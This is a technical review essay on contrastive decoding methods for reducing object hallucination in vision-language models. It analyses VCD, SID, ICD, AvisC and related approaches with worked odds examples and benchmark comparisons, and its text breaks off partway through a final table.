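Suppose someone asks how many legs an animal has, and the picture is slightly confusing. The prior odds are 9:1 for four legs over five, and the evidence from the picture is 4:1 for five, so the correct odds are 9:4 for four. At $\alpha = 1$, VCD squares the evidence and gets 9:16, which changes the answer to five. Nine of every 13 such pictures would show an animal with four legs, so under greedy decoding VCD would lower the number of right answers from nine to four. Any contrast strength above about 0.6 changes the answer to five. In general, VCD overturns a correctly weighed answer when the prior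 odds lie between $L$ and $L^{1+\alpha}$, where $L$ now stands for the odds from the evidence. In this example, that range is 4 to 16.

The correction can help a model that gives the image too little weight. If the model raises the likelihood to a power $\lambda$ below 1, VCD raises it to $(1+\alpha)\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the model would treat the 4:1 evidence as 2:1 and give odds of 9:2 for four, which VCD with $\alpha = 1$ would correct to exactly 9:4. With the same $\alpha$, the weight ends up closer to the right value only if $\lambda$ is below two thirds. Above that, VCD overshoots by more than the model originally fell short. Fixing $\alpha$ therefore means assuming that the model underweights the image to roughly the same degree on every question and for every word, whereas M3ID at least lets the correction grow with the length of the text.

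Text-only contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a smaller language model, has a similar problem. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024) calls it "obvious blindness". Given clues that point to bees, both models score "Bees" highly, but only the larger one also gives weight to "Invertebrates". The subtraction can then put "Invertebrates" first, which is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports better reasoning overall, but also more arithmetic errors in a sample of 100 maths problems and somewhat worse factual recall. These results are only suggestive for VCD, which uses a degraded image rather than a smaller model.

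*NoLan* (2026), which also suppresses language priors, concedes that doing so can distort the ranking of other tokens. In defense of the approach, it reports that VCD reduces LLaVA-1.5's entropy on POPE from 0.65 to 0.46 and that NoLan reduces it further. But counting the evidence twice tends to make a model more confident whether or not it is right, so low entropy is weak evidence that the decoding is sound.

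### The cost in coherence and time

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *ClearSight* that subtracting the prior makes the text less coherent and accurate, and that VCD's second run makes decoding too slow. In separate work, they traced VCD's POPE gains to extra yes answers and less random sampling.

Their main evidence on quality comes from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark that includes objects COCO doesn't cover. VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's CIDEr score, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions, from 78.7 to 65.7. That is a fall of 17%, though the paper's text gives 45%, 19% and 18% in different places. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 68.0% to 64.5%.

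These figures show a loss of accuracy more clearly than a loss of coherence. A fluent caption can score badly on CIDEr because it names the wrong things, and a ScienceQA answer is a single letter, too short to show incoherence. In one of the paper's examples, VCD describes a basket of apples, oranges, bananas and grapes in fluent English, while the description presented as corrected mentions only cut purple fruit.

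In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to grade the text of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 200 COCO photos on a scale of 1 to 5, with the length set at 64 or 256 tokens.

| Method | Text quality, 64 tokens | Text quality, 256 tokens | Captions with a hallucinated object, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.97 | 4.46 | 67.5% |
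| VCD | 4.93 | 4.53 | 82.5% |
| M3ID | 4.85 | 2.39 | 62.0% |

VCD's text was as good as text from greedy decoding but contained more hallucinations. M3ID reduced hallucinations but ruined the long captions. The coherence objection therefore holds for M3ID, but this test doesn't support it for VCD. Min and colleagues wrote their own version of M3ID because no public code existed, so the result may not hold for other versions.

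Function words probably explain the difference. Across 5,000 descriptions, Min and colleagues found that predictions with and without the image were nearly the same for words such as "are" and "not", and differed much more for adjectives and proper nouns. At VCD's strength, the subtraction has little effect when the two scores are nearly equal. But M3ID's strength, growing at its usual rate, exceeds 160 after 256 tokens, enough for a tiny difference in scores to override grammar.

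Their method supports this explanation. It summarizes the text so far, so that the model relies more on the image, but uses the summary only when predicting nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and numbers. Using the summary for every word lowered the quality grade from 4.84 to 4.06, although the share of captions with a hallucinated object also fell, from 43% to 39%. Using the ordinary prior for function words preserved most of the reduction in hallucination and nearly all of the quality.

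The slowdown is easier to establish. Yin and colleagues report that, for the 7B model, VCD raised the average time per NoCaps caption from 0.46 to 1.09 seconds. On POPE, it raised the time per question from 0.111 to 0.210 seconds and memory use from 14.5 to 15.7 gigabytes. Leng and colleagues call the overhead minimal compared with methods that need extra training, but roughly doubling the time per answer is a serious drawback for someone running a model at scale.

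### Strengthening the image inside the model

*ClearSight* starts from the same premise as VCD's proponents, that models give the image too little weight, but proposes correcting this before the model produces its scores. Yin and colleagues first looked for the layers where the image influences the answer. On 500 POPE questions, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Information flow from the image to the question mattered most in layers 8 to 15. In those layers, the text paid much less attention to the image than to the system prompt, the fixed opening text that describes the assistant's role.

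Their method, visual amplification fusion (VAF), selects the half of the attention heads in each of these layers that attend most to the image. It then changes their raw attention scores $z$ before the softmax:

$$z \to (1+a)\,z \;\text{ for image tokens}, \qquad z \to (1-b)\,z \;\text{ for the system prompt}$$

The defaults are $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.1$. Raw scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 1.15 lowers it. As printed, the formula therefore increases attention to image regions with positive scores and can reduce it elsewhere.

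The table compares the methods under greedy decoding, with the 7B LLaVA-1.5 before each slash and the 13B model after it.

| Measure | Greedy | VCD | VAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, COCO random (accuracy, %) | 88.2 / 88.4 | 88.5 / 88.6 | 89.8 / 90.2 |
| POPE, GQA adversarial (accuracy, %) | 76.3 / 78.5 | 75.2 / 78.7 | 79.7 / 80.8 |
| MME, four hallucination parts | 610 / 638 | 608 / 638 | 637 / 662 |
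| ScienceQA (accuracy, %) | 68.0 / 71.6 | 64.5 / 70.0 | 68.5 / 71.7 |
| NoCaps (CIDEr) | 78.7 / 82.6 | 65.7 / 68.9 | 78.8 / 82.3 |
| Seconds per POPE question | 0.111 / 0.173 | 0.210 / 0.392 | 0.116 / 0.175 |

On these two sets of POPE questions, VAF reduced yes answers where the 7B model gave too many and increased them where it gave too few, so its gains don't come from a uniform push towards yes. On the adversarial GQA questions, the rate of false yes answers, calculated from the printed accuracy and recall, fell from about 37% to 29%, while the rate of correct ones fell only from 89% to 88%. On the random COCO questions, where the model says no too often, correct yes answers rose from 82% to 86% and false ones from about 5% to 7%.

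The figures for VCD are less trustworthy. In *ClearSight*, VCD raises the 7B model's rate of correct yes answers on the random COCO questions by only 0.3 points. In the same researchers' other paper, which also uses greedy decoding, the rise is almost nine points. The summary of the POPE results also lists VCD at 78.1% on the adversarial questions, but the scores for the three image collections average 76.6%, which is below greedy decoding. VAF may still be the better method, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

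Emphasizing the image too much can also hurt performance when the emphasis is applied inside the model. VAF's accuracy on POPE starts to fall when $a$ exceeds 0.25. Amplifying the image in every attention head, instead of the selected half, left POPE almost unchanged but lowered the 7B model's NoCaps score from 78.8 to 76.4. VAF needs no control, but someone still has to choose how much to weight the image.

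### Matching the contrast to the question

*MAD* (modality-adaptive decoding) keeps the subtraction but varies its strength according to what the question requires. It works with models that take both video and sound, where one input can cause errors about the other. For example, a model shown a hammer may wrongly report hearing it.

Before the model answers, MAD prompts it to say which input the question requires: audio, video or both. It applies a softmax to the logits of those three words to get weights $w_a$, $w_v$ and $w_b$, which sum to 1. For "Can you hear seagulls?", the weights were 0.53 for audio, 0.22 for video and 0.25 for both. MAD multiplies each weight by a base strength $\gamma$, set to 2.5, and uses the products as the contrast strengths for four runs: one with both inputs clear, one with only the audio degraded, one with only the video degraded, and one with both degraded.

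The full formula is long, but it becomes simple if the prior $P$, the video's contribution $V$ and the sound's contribution $A$ add up as in the ideal case. Dividing by four, which doesn't affect greedy decoding, gives

$$P \;+\; \frac{3+\gamma(w_v+w_b)}{4}\,V \;+\; \frac{3+\gamma(w_a+w_b)}{4}\,A$$

For the seagull question, the sound counts 1.24 times and the picture 1.04 times. No input can count more than 1.375 times, and one that the model scores as irrelevant can count as little as 0.75 times. This is a much smaller adjustment than in VCD, which counts the image twice. In the legs example, even the maximum weight would give odds of 9 to 6.7, and the answer would still be four.

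The experiments used CMM and AVHBench, two benchmarks where a misleading input or a language prior can cause errors. VCD-Extended subtracts all three degraded runs with equal weight. AVCD, an earlier audio-visual method, uses attention to choose which inputs to degrade, but doesn't adapt to the question.

| Decoding | VideoLLaMA2-AV: CMM | VideoLLaMA2-AV: AVHBench | Qwen2.5-Omni: CMM | Qwen2.5-Omni: AVHBench |
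|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| VCD-Extended | 76.4% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| AVCD | 75.8% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| MAD | 81.3% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

The losses with VCD-Extended on AVHBench fit the concern about a fixed contrast, but adapting to the question accounts for only a small part of MAD's gain. With all three weights fixed at one third, VideoLLaMA2-AV reached 79.4% on CMM, which is about three quarters of the full improvement. On the CMM questions where language habits mislead the model, equal and adaptive weights both scored 77.5%. The adaptive weights helped mainly where the model relied too heavily on the video, so they support separating sight from sound more than they support protecting a useful language prior.

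A question can need the image even when the model isn't underusing it. A question about the number of legs needs the picture, so MAD would strengthen the contrast even if the model already weighed the picture correctly. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) subtracts the prior only when the prior conflicts with the prediction made from the image. That should leave grammar and obvious answers unchanged, but a conflict doesn't show whether the prior or the image-based prediction is wrong.

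### What the plausibility cut-off protects

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the output from a distorted image can still follow the rules of language and common sense. They rely on the plausibility cut-off to protect such output, which is proponents' standard answer to the worry about useful priors.

The cut-off works well when the clear run makes one word much more probable than the others. Suppose the prior odds for four legs are 300:1 and the evidence for five is 20:1. The correct odds are 15:1 for four. Without the cut-off, VCD would square the evidence and prefer five by 400 to 300. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off removes "five" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "four". The same rule keeps the output grammatical where only one word fits.

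In the original example, where the correct odds are 9:4, "five" has 44% of the probability of "four" and easily passes the cut-off. The cut-off excludes unlikely tokens but doesn't restore the correct odds among the rest, so it offers no protection on close questions, where a sound prior matters most. It also keeps any hallucination that has a high probability in the clear run.

The cut-off can even remove a sensible answer that the model could otherwise have given. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a model should say that it can't tell. The tests included 512 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind users. The photo doesn't contain the answer to 166 of them. With VCD, all five models with detailed results abstained on fewer of these unanswerable questions. The share fell from 25% to 6% for LLaVA-Mistral, but only from 16%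 to 15% for Qwen3-VL. The scores for answers also fell, by 1.7 to 4.0 points. VCD did better at recognising dishes in photos, raising the accuracy of four of the five models by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

An instruction that permits abstaining only partly solves the problem. In 875 comparisons from the dish photos, no abstention token passed the cut-off without the instruction, and about a third passed with it. The subtraction then worked against those that passed. In about three quarters of the comparisons where both the abstention and the rival answer passed, the instruction favoured abstaining more in the degraded run than in the clear one. A model given a noisy image has good reason to say that it can't tell, but VCD treats this caution as a bias and subtracts it.

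Zhang and colleagues therefore give the instruction only to an additional run on the clear image, and add to its score a contrast computed without the instruction:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{clear, instructed}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{clear}} - \ell_{\text{degraded}}\right)$$

This takes 1.41 times as long as giving the instruction to both runs of VCD. With the same wording, it raised the share of dish questions that ended in a correct answer or a justified abstention by 0.4 to 2.5 points for four of five models, and lowered it by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL. The instruction itself often had a larger effect. Without any contrast, the instruction raised InternVL3.5's share from 17.1% to 27.2%, though it lowered MiniCPM-V2.6's from 43.2% to 40.0%.

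## Whether the difference favours objects that are in the image

VCD helps a true object against a false one only if the true object has the larger contrast. Two groups measured this directly in 2026, and both found that VCD's contrast hardly favours objects in the image. They reached different conclusions about other contrastive methods.

Let A be an object in the picture and B one that isn't, and write $M$ for A's margin over B within a run. The difference between the two contrasts is then

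$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B = M_{\text{clear}} - M_{\text{degraded}}$$

The contrast therefore favours A over B exactly when A's score relative to B's is higher in the clear run than in the degraded run. The signs of the separate contrasts don't matter, so A gains as much on B when their contrasts are −1 and −2 as when they are +5 and +4. This makes the intuition described in *MAD*, that real objects have a large contrast and hallucinated ones almost none, stricter than the method needs.

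A contrast that favours the object in the image can still be useless. If the degraded run gives objects A and B the same score, the difference between their contrasts equals the margin between them in the clear run, so it favours whichever object the clear run already preferred. Contrasting against such a run only makes sampling less random. This makes the results of both studies harder to interpret.

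### Nine thousand yes/no questions

Bendre and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 7B on the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photos. They tested VCD and two other methods. In self-introspective decoding (SID), the second run keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. In instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), the second run uses the undamaged image with a misleading instruction.

They read the model's provisional answer at every layer with the logit lens, which feeds a layer's internal state straight into the model's final output step. This gives a value at each layer for $D$, the contrast for "yes" minus the contrast for "no".

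They then kept only the questions that the model answered yes with the clear image. For VCD, 3,453 of these answers were correct and 257 were hallucinations. A useful correction would push the hallucinations further from yes than the correct answers. The AUC measures this as the chance that $D$ is lower for a randomly chosen hallucination than for a randomly chosen correct yes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

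| Method | AUC | Mean $D$, hallucinated yes | Mean $D$, correct yes | Hallucinations pushed towards yes | Object presence readable from second run (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 0.777 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 0.940 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 0.799 |

The 95% interval for VCD's AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so its shift did not predict which answers were hallucinated. At every layer, whether the answer was a hallucination explained less than 1% of the variation in $D$ for VCD and less than 3% for the other two methods.

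For the last column, Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the second run's internal state whether the object was in the picture. They argue that the evidence survives in both runs and so largely cancels. This is convincing for ICD, since its second run has the whole picture, but it is only part of the explanation for VCD. The same kind of classifier reached 0.958 by layer 8 with the clear image, so the noise removed a good deal of the evidence. Under the earlier algebra, if the evidence partly survives, the correction is weaker but still in the right direction.

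Another possibility is that many of the 257 hallucinations came from something in the picture, such as a shape that resembles the object. The image would then have made "yes" more likely for these questions too, and the contrast would be about as large as it was for real objects.

The layer-by-layer results add less than they seem to. A classifier could detect hallucinations by layer 12, while VCD's average shift on them stayed near 0.2 up to that point, peaked at 17.9 in layer 19 and fell back to 3.3 at the output. But Bendre and colleagues concede that a late shift could still be informed. They also checked the logit lens against the model's actual answers only at the last layer, and that doesn't show that the middle-layer readings mean much. The figures in the table don't depend on those readings, because they come from the output layer.

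### Why 96.5% is less damning than it looks

The model had answered yes to every question in that comparison, so every clear-run margin was above zero. If the degraded run's margin were always zero, contrastive decoding would push 100% of the hallucinations further towards yes without changing any greedy answer.

The averages over all 9,000 questions suggest that something like this happened. VCD's average $D$ was +1.23 overall and about +3.6 on the questions answered yes, so it must have been about −0.4 on those answered no. SID's overall average was +0.63, which implies about −1.0 on the questions answered no. Both methods therefore tended to strengthen whatever answer the model had already given, and VCD added a general push towards yes.

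The same selection could inflate the AUC. Correct yes answers probably have larger clear-run margins than hallucinated ones, and if the second-run margin were zero, $D$ would equal the clear-run margin. An AUC above 0.5 would then reflect confidence already measured in the first run. One could test whether the second run adds anything by predicting an object's presence from the clear-run margin alone, and then from the margin and $D$ together. Bendre and colleagues don't report this test, though one of their checks comes close.

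In that check, they replaced each question's $D$ with the method's average $D$ over all the questions. The average is the same for every image, so the replacement should remove any useful information in $D$ and accuracy should fall.

| Method | Greedy decoding | With each question's own $D$ | With the method's average $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% |
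| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% |

For VCD and SID, accuracy rose instead. The variation between questions had lowered VCD's accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 130 questions. This is stronger evidence than the earlier result for the best constant, because choosing that constant required the correct answers and computing the method's own average doesn't. The result shows that the variation is harmful on these questions at the usual weight. It doesn't prove that $D$ contains no information, because VCD gives $D$ a fixed weight and a smaller one might work better.

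An insensitive test can also produce a null result, so Bendre and colleagues checked theirs with an artificial shift that lowered the score for "yes" in proportion to the classifier's estimate that the object was absent. This shift reached an AUC of 0.885. They also added small amounts of selective shift to VCD's shifts and found that the test could detect 0.15 logits, whereas VCD's shifts averaged 3.64 logits in size. The test should therefore have detected a selective component even a twentieth the size of VCD's typical shift.

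### Contrasts in captions

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 COCO photos. Greedy decoding produced the lowest share of captions with a hallucinated object, given earlier, and the lowest share of object mentions that were hallucinated.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17.3% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| VCD | 17.4% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
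| SID | 15.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Greedy | 13.9% | 7.3% | 8.1% |

Greedy decoding beat both contrastive methods on all three models, so someone who only wants fewer hallucinations has little reason to do the second run. Comparing each method with the cut-off alone is a fairer test of the contrast, because all of these runs sample. The contrast made results worse in five of the six cases. In the sixth, SID on LLaVA-1.5, slightly fewer captions contained a hallucination than with the cut-off alone (51.8% against 53.4%), but with 500 captions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

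Next they replaced the contrast with random numbers with the same average and spread, and kept the cut-off. On LLaVA-1.5, 51.4% of captions contained a hallucination with the random numbers and 57.2% with VCD. The corresponding figures for SID were 51.5% and 51.8%. If VCD's contrast carried useful information about objects, the random numbers should have done worse.

Bendre and colleagues recorded whether the contrast was positive or negative for each object the model named. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD's contrast was positive for 66.5% of the hallucinated objects and 61.1% of the real ones. They conclude that VCD amplifies hallucinations more often than it suppresses them.

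This count has a selection effect. If the contrast lowers a hallucinated word's score enough, the word doesn't appear in the caption and isn't counted, so the count over-represents hallucinations that the contrast failed to suppress. An analysis in an appendix mostly avoids this by including every object word among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote it. The table shows the average contrasts for these candidates.

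| Model | VCD, real objects | VCD, hallucinated | SID, real objects | SID, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.33 | −0.25 | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3 8B | −0.03 | −0.02 | +1.08 | +0.43 |

For VCD, the apparent tendency to amplify hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5 disappears, leaving almost no difference. But SID's average is higher for real objects on all three models. Bendre and colleagues still count SID as selective only on LLaVA-1.5, because they look for a method that raises most real objects and lowers most hallucinated ones. The condition at the start of this section requires only a larger rise for real objects, so their appendix contradicts their general claim that the adjustment has no hallucination-specific signal.

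These averages pool words from different steps and images, but a change that shifts every candidate at a step equally doesn't affect which one is chosen. A better test would compare objects that are in the image with objects that aren't when both are candidates at the same step.

### Choosing among five objects

Chen and colleagues designed CONCOR for this purpose. It contains 2,000 COCO photos, each with five object names labelled A to E. The model must give the letter of the one object that is visible. Of the four absent objects, one often appears alongside something in the photo, one fits the scene as a whole, one doesn't fit the scene, and one is random. For a photo annotated with a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the correct answer was the backpack, and the wrong ones were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink.

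The model sees each question with the names in five different orders, so that every name appears once at every letter. Chen and colleagues take the logits of the letters in both runs, before any cut-off, and average each object's contrast over the five orders. Their main measure, the Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM), compares the true object with the average of the false ones:

$$\text{CGM} = \Delta_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{false}} \Delta_{\text{false}}$$

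A positive value means the contrast favours the true object. Since every answer is a letter, a general push towards yes can't affect the result.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which answered 71.1% of the questions correctly with ordinary sampling. The last two columns show how many answers each method changed at the usual contrast strength, $\alpha = 1$. The table also includes AvisC.

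| Method | Mean CGM | CGM positive | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 3$ | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | +0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | +1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | +3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 | 15 |

VCD's contrast favoured the false objects on most questions, though the average effect was close to zero. Tripling its strength made the losses larger, as expected if the direction is often wrong. An average can also mislead, as it does for SID, which corrected the most answers. On the answers SID spoiled, it lowered the true object's score by 0.76 on average and raised the winning false object's score by 1.52. A stronger contrast made these mistakes larger too, and accuracy fell.

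VCD's weakness doesn't depend much on how Chen and colleagues chose the false names. Its mean CGM was −0.106 when the false names fitted the scene and −0.034 when they were random. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from the earlier example of the chair and the dining table.

The results for other models are less consistent. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, VCD's CGM was positive on 60.8% of questions and averaged +0.178, yet accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%. A contrast can favour the true object on average and still cause errors when the answer is close. On InstructBLIP 13B, ICD's CGM was positive on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. SID and AvisC raised accuracy on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested.

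### How much of the gain is less random sampling

CONCOR removes the bias towards answering yes, but the accuracy figures come from sampling, and Chen and colleagues give no greedy-decoding baseline. A positive CGM can raise sampled accuracy without correcting any error in the model's ranking of the objects.

Suppose the model gives the true object a probability of 50% and each of the four false ones 12.5%, in every order. CONCOR counts a question as correct if the model gets at least three of the five orders right, which here happens half the time. Now add a degraded run that gives all five objects the same score. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected probabilities are proportional to the squares of the original ones:

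$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 4 \times 0.125^2} = 0.8$$

The chance of getting at least three of five right rises from 50% to 94%. The CGM would be $\ln 4$, about 1.39, slightly more than SID's average. But the degraded run contributed nothing, and greedy decoding would have been right every time without it.

A high rate of positive CGM is also easier to achieve than it seems, because the formula compares the true object's score with the average score of the false ones. A model can score the true object well above that average and still rank one false object first. If the run on the degraded image favours none of the objects, CGM for that question would be positive even though greedy decoding would get it wrong.

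ICD's CGM was positive on 93.6% of questions, even though its second run uses the same undamaged picture as the first. A positive CGM therefore doesn't mean that the difference isolates the picture's contribution.

This objection doesn't help VCD, because an undecided control would have given it a clearly positive CGM too. Its value near zero suggests that noise changes the scores in ways that have little to do with which object is present. Sharper sampling alone also can't explain why SID got worse at $\alpha = 3$. But the gains for ICD and AvisC grew with the contrast strength, as one would expect from sharper sampling. Only greedy runs with and without the contrast could show how much of those gains sharper sampling doesn't explain.

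### AvisC and the false yes

AvisC is the best candidate for a contrast that works, because on POPE it increased correct yes answers and reduced incorrect ones. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, based it on what they call blind tokens, a few image tokens that receive much of the model's attention even when they contain nothing relevant. In their examples, blanking these tokens barely changed the answer, while blanking all the others left yes and no nearly equally likely.

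The method averages attention over the layers that attend most to the image, and treats a token as blind if its attention is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The second run keeps the blind tokens and sets all the others to zero. SID does almost the opposite, keeping tokens that receive little attention. Both papers report that the tokens they keep are a poor guide to the answer. Both results are possible because the papers measure attention at different layers and keep different numbers of tokens.

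Woo and colleagues tested AvisC on POPE with a contrast strength of 3 for InstructBLIP and 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5, and VCD with a strength of 1. The rates below are calculated from their accuracy and recall figures for COCO. Each cell gives the share of questions answered yes, first for objects in the image and then for objects not in it.

| Model and questions | Baseline | VCD | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|
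| InstructBLIP, random | 81% / 17% | 83% / 16% | 83% / 5% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 83% / 36% | 82% / 31% | 84% / 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 86% / 17% | 88% / 18% | 88% / 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 87% / 33% | 87% / 35% | 88% / 33% |

The drop in false "yes" answers is large for InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, the drop disappears on the adversarial questions, where the absent objects fit the scene and a real improvement in grounding would matter most.

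Chen and colleagues used a strength of 1 for every method, and they describe AvisC's POPE results, given earlier, as genuine suppression of hallucination. But their baseline uses sampling. Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on the same three sets of questions with greedy decoding. Their counts with no second run give 76.7% true yeses and 5.7% false ones, compared with 76.0% and 7.0% for AvisC. The prompts may have differed, but AvisC seems to have recovered only part of the accuracy lost to sampling.

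Woo and colleagues saw nearly even answers from blind tokens, which fits this explanation. If the second run's margin is close to zero, AvisC mostly multiplies the clear run's margin, by a factor of 3.5 at a strength of 2.5. Sampling would then behave much like greedy decoding.

The model's answers also depend heavily on what AvisC replaces the tokens with. On the random questions, using ones instead of zeros made LLaVA-1.5 answer yes for 97% of present objects and 37% of absent ones. Using noise gave 83% and 6%. The blind tokens were the same each time, so the difference comes from how the model responds to the filler.

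AvisC's results on captions are mixed. On the AMBER benchmark, Woo and colleagues limited LLaVA-1.5's descriptions to 64 tokens and found that AvisC reduced the share containing a hallucination from 31.0% to 25.6%. Chen and colleagues allowed 256 tokens, and the share rose with AvisC from 46.4% to 48.0%. They also used a weaker contrast, so length may not fully explain the different results.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AvisC's wording leads to more hallucination later in the text. When the ordinary model completed the beginning of a description, its hallucination rate was 21.3% after its own openings and 23.3% after AvisC's. In a related test, they made two versions of each of 120 openings, adding a sentence full of colours and adjectives to one and a plain sentence of similar purpose to the other. Hallucinations appeared in 38 of the continuations after the colourful sentence and in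 24 after the plain one. However, this may simply be because the model mentioned more objects after the colourful sentence, 195 compared with 135. The share of mentions that were false was almost the same, at 24.1% after the colourful sentence and 23.7% after the plain one.

*First Logit Boosting* (2026) tracks the probabilities of true and hallucinated words through captions. It similarly concludes that contrastive methods correct one decoding step at a time and fail to keep a long text tied to the image. A contrast that favours the right object at one position could therefore still produce a worse description.

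### Whether the two studies disagree

VCD did poorly in both tests. Bendre and colleagues measured how the balance of yes and no shifts when one object is in question, while Chen and colleagues measured how objects compete with each other. A large push towards yes shows up in the first test but can't in the second, so VCD's failure to favour real objects isn't just a side effect of POPE's yes/no format.

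They also rank the methods in the same order. SID comes first, then ICD, then VCD, both in how well they separated true from false in Bendre and colleagues' yes/no test and in mean CGM on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The two groups disagree about what this means. Bendre and colleagues require a correction to make the model less likely to answer yes about absent objects, while Chen and colleagues require only that it raise the scores of true objects relative to false ones. Chen and colleagues' requirement is the right one for a choice among objects. On a yes/no question, a method could meet it and still produce more false yeses, unless someone also moved the threshold for answering yes.

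Bendre and colleagues therefore overgeneralize from three methods when they conclude that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination. But Chen and colleagues haven't shown that the better methods beat greedy decoding, the comparison that would justify a second run.

### Other pictures and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from COCO, whose labels miss some objects in the photos. Chen and colleagues removed 10% or 20% of the labels from 200 photos to test whether such gaps could change their results. The order of the methods stayed the same, and VCD's CGM was positive on 44% to 46% of questions. They also used 200 photos each from Open Images and Objects365, which cover different objects. VCD's mean CGM was −0.055 on Open Images and −0.114 on Objects365, while AvisC's was +3.4 and +2.8. The finding about VCD is therefore not specific to COCO, at least for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

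Food is a possible exception. Zhang and colleagues found that VCD improved the recognition of dishes for four of the five models with detailed results. They used greedy decoding on 2,424 photos from 101 classes of dish, so neither the cut-off nor less random sampling can explain the gains. Noise may be a better control for food, because many dishes look broadly alike and differ in fine detail. Given the noised picture, a model would then score several similar dishes about equally, and the subtraction would favour the one that matches the detail in the original. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by measuring the contrasts of competing dishes.

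*Staying VIGILant* (2026) also reports a substantial benefit from VCD on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but little after further training that exposes the model to visual contrasts. It compares VCD with standard decoding and doesn't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the cut-off, so its results don't conflict with the finding that VCD's contrast is unselective.

The range of models tested is a more serious limit. Bendre and colleagues examined the yes/no shift only on LLaVA-1.5 7B and used two newer models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for captions. CONCOR covers the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, all from 2023. Zhang and colleagues tested nine open models from six families, including Qwen3-VL, but they measured answers and abstentions, not whether the contrast favoured objects that were in the image.

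There seems to be no published test of VCD on a closed frontier model, and outsiders would struggle to run one because the method requires the scores of all the plausible tokens in both runs and control over which token comes next. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer provides token probabilities for its reasoning models, that Anthropic never has, and that Google disabled them for Gemini 3.x. The companies could run the test themselves, and anyone with enough computing power could run it on the largest open models.

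For yes/no questions, an outsider could estimate the contrast by asking a closed model the same question many times with the clear image and with a noised one, then comparing how often it answers yes. This would take many repetitions when the model is confident. The median margin in Bendre and colleagues' yes answers, 3.16, corresponds to a yes about 96% of the time, so a few stray noes would change the estimate considerably. But this method would be enough to find out whether noise pushes a current model towards no, as it does LLaVA-1.5, and whether it does so more for absent objects than for present ones.

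## What happens when the language prior decides both runs

Contrastive decoding can only use what differs between the two runs. If the language prior produces the same wrong answer with the clear image and the degraded one, the two sets of scores are much alike, and subtracting one from the other still leaves the wrong answer with the highest score. Two recent methods treat such cases in opposite ways.

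### When subtraction can correct a wrong answer

Let $M$ be the margin of the true answer over the false one in the clear run, and $M'$ the same margin in the degraded run. The model is wrong, so $M$ is negative. The corrected margin is $(1+\alpha)M - \alpha M'$, and the answer changes only if this is above zero, which requires

$$M' < \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,M$$

At the usual contrast strength of 1, the limit is $2M$, as it was when a correct no became a false yes in the earlier chair example. A larger $\alpha$ moves the limit closer to $M$ but never past it. If the two runs have equal margins, the corrected margin is $M$ for any $\alpha$. If the false answer's margin is smaller in the degraded run than in the clear run, subtraction makes the error worse.

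The degraded run's odds for the false answer must exceed the square of the clear run's odds for that answer. The table gives this requirement for two candidates at $\alpha = 1$, with the plausibility cut-off at 0.1.

| False answer in the clear run | False answer needed in the degraded run | Can VCD correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | above 69% | Yes |
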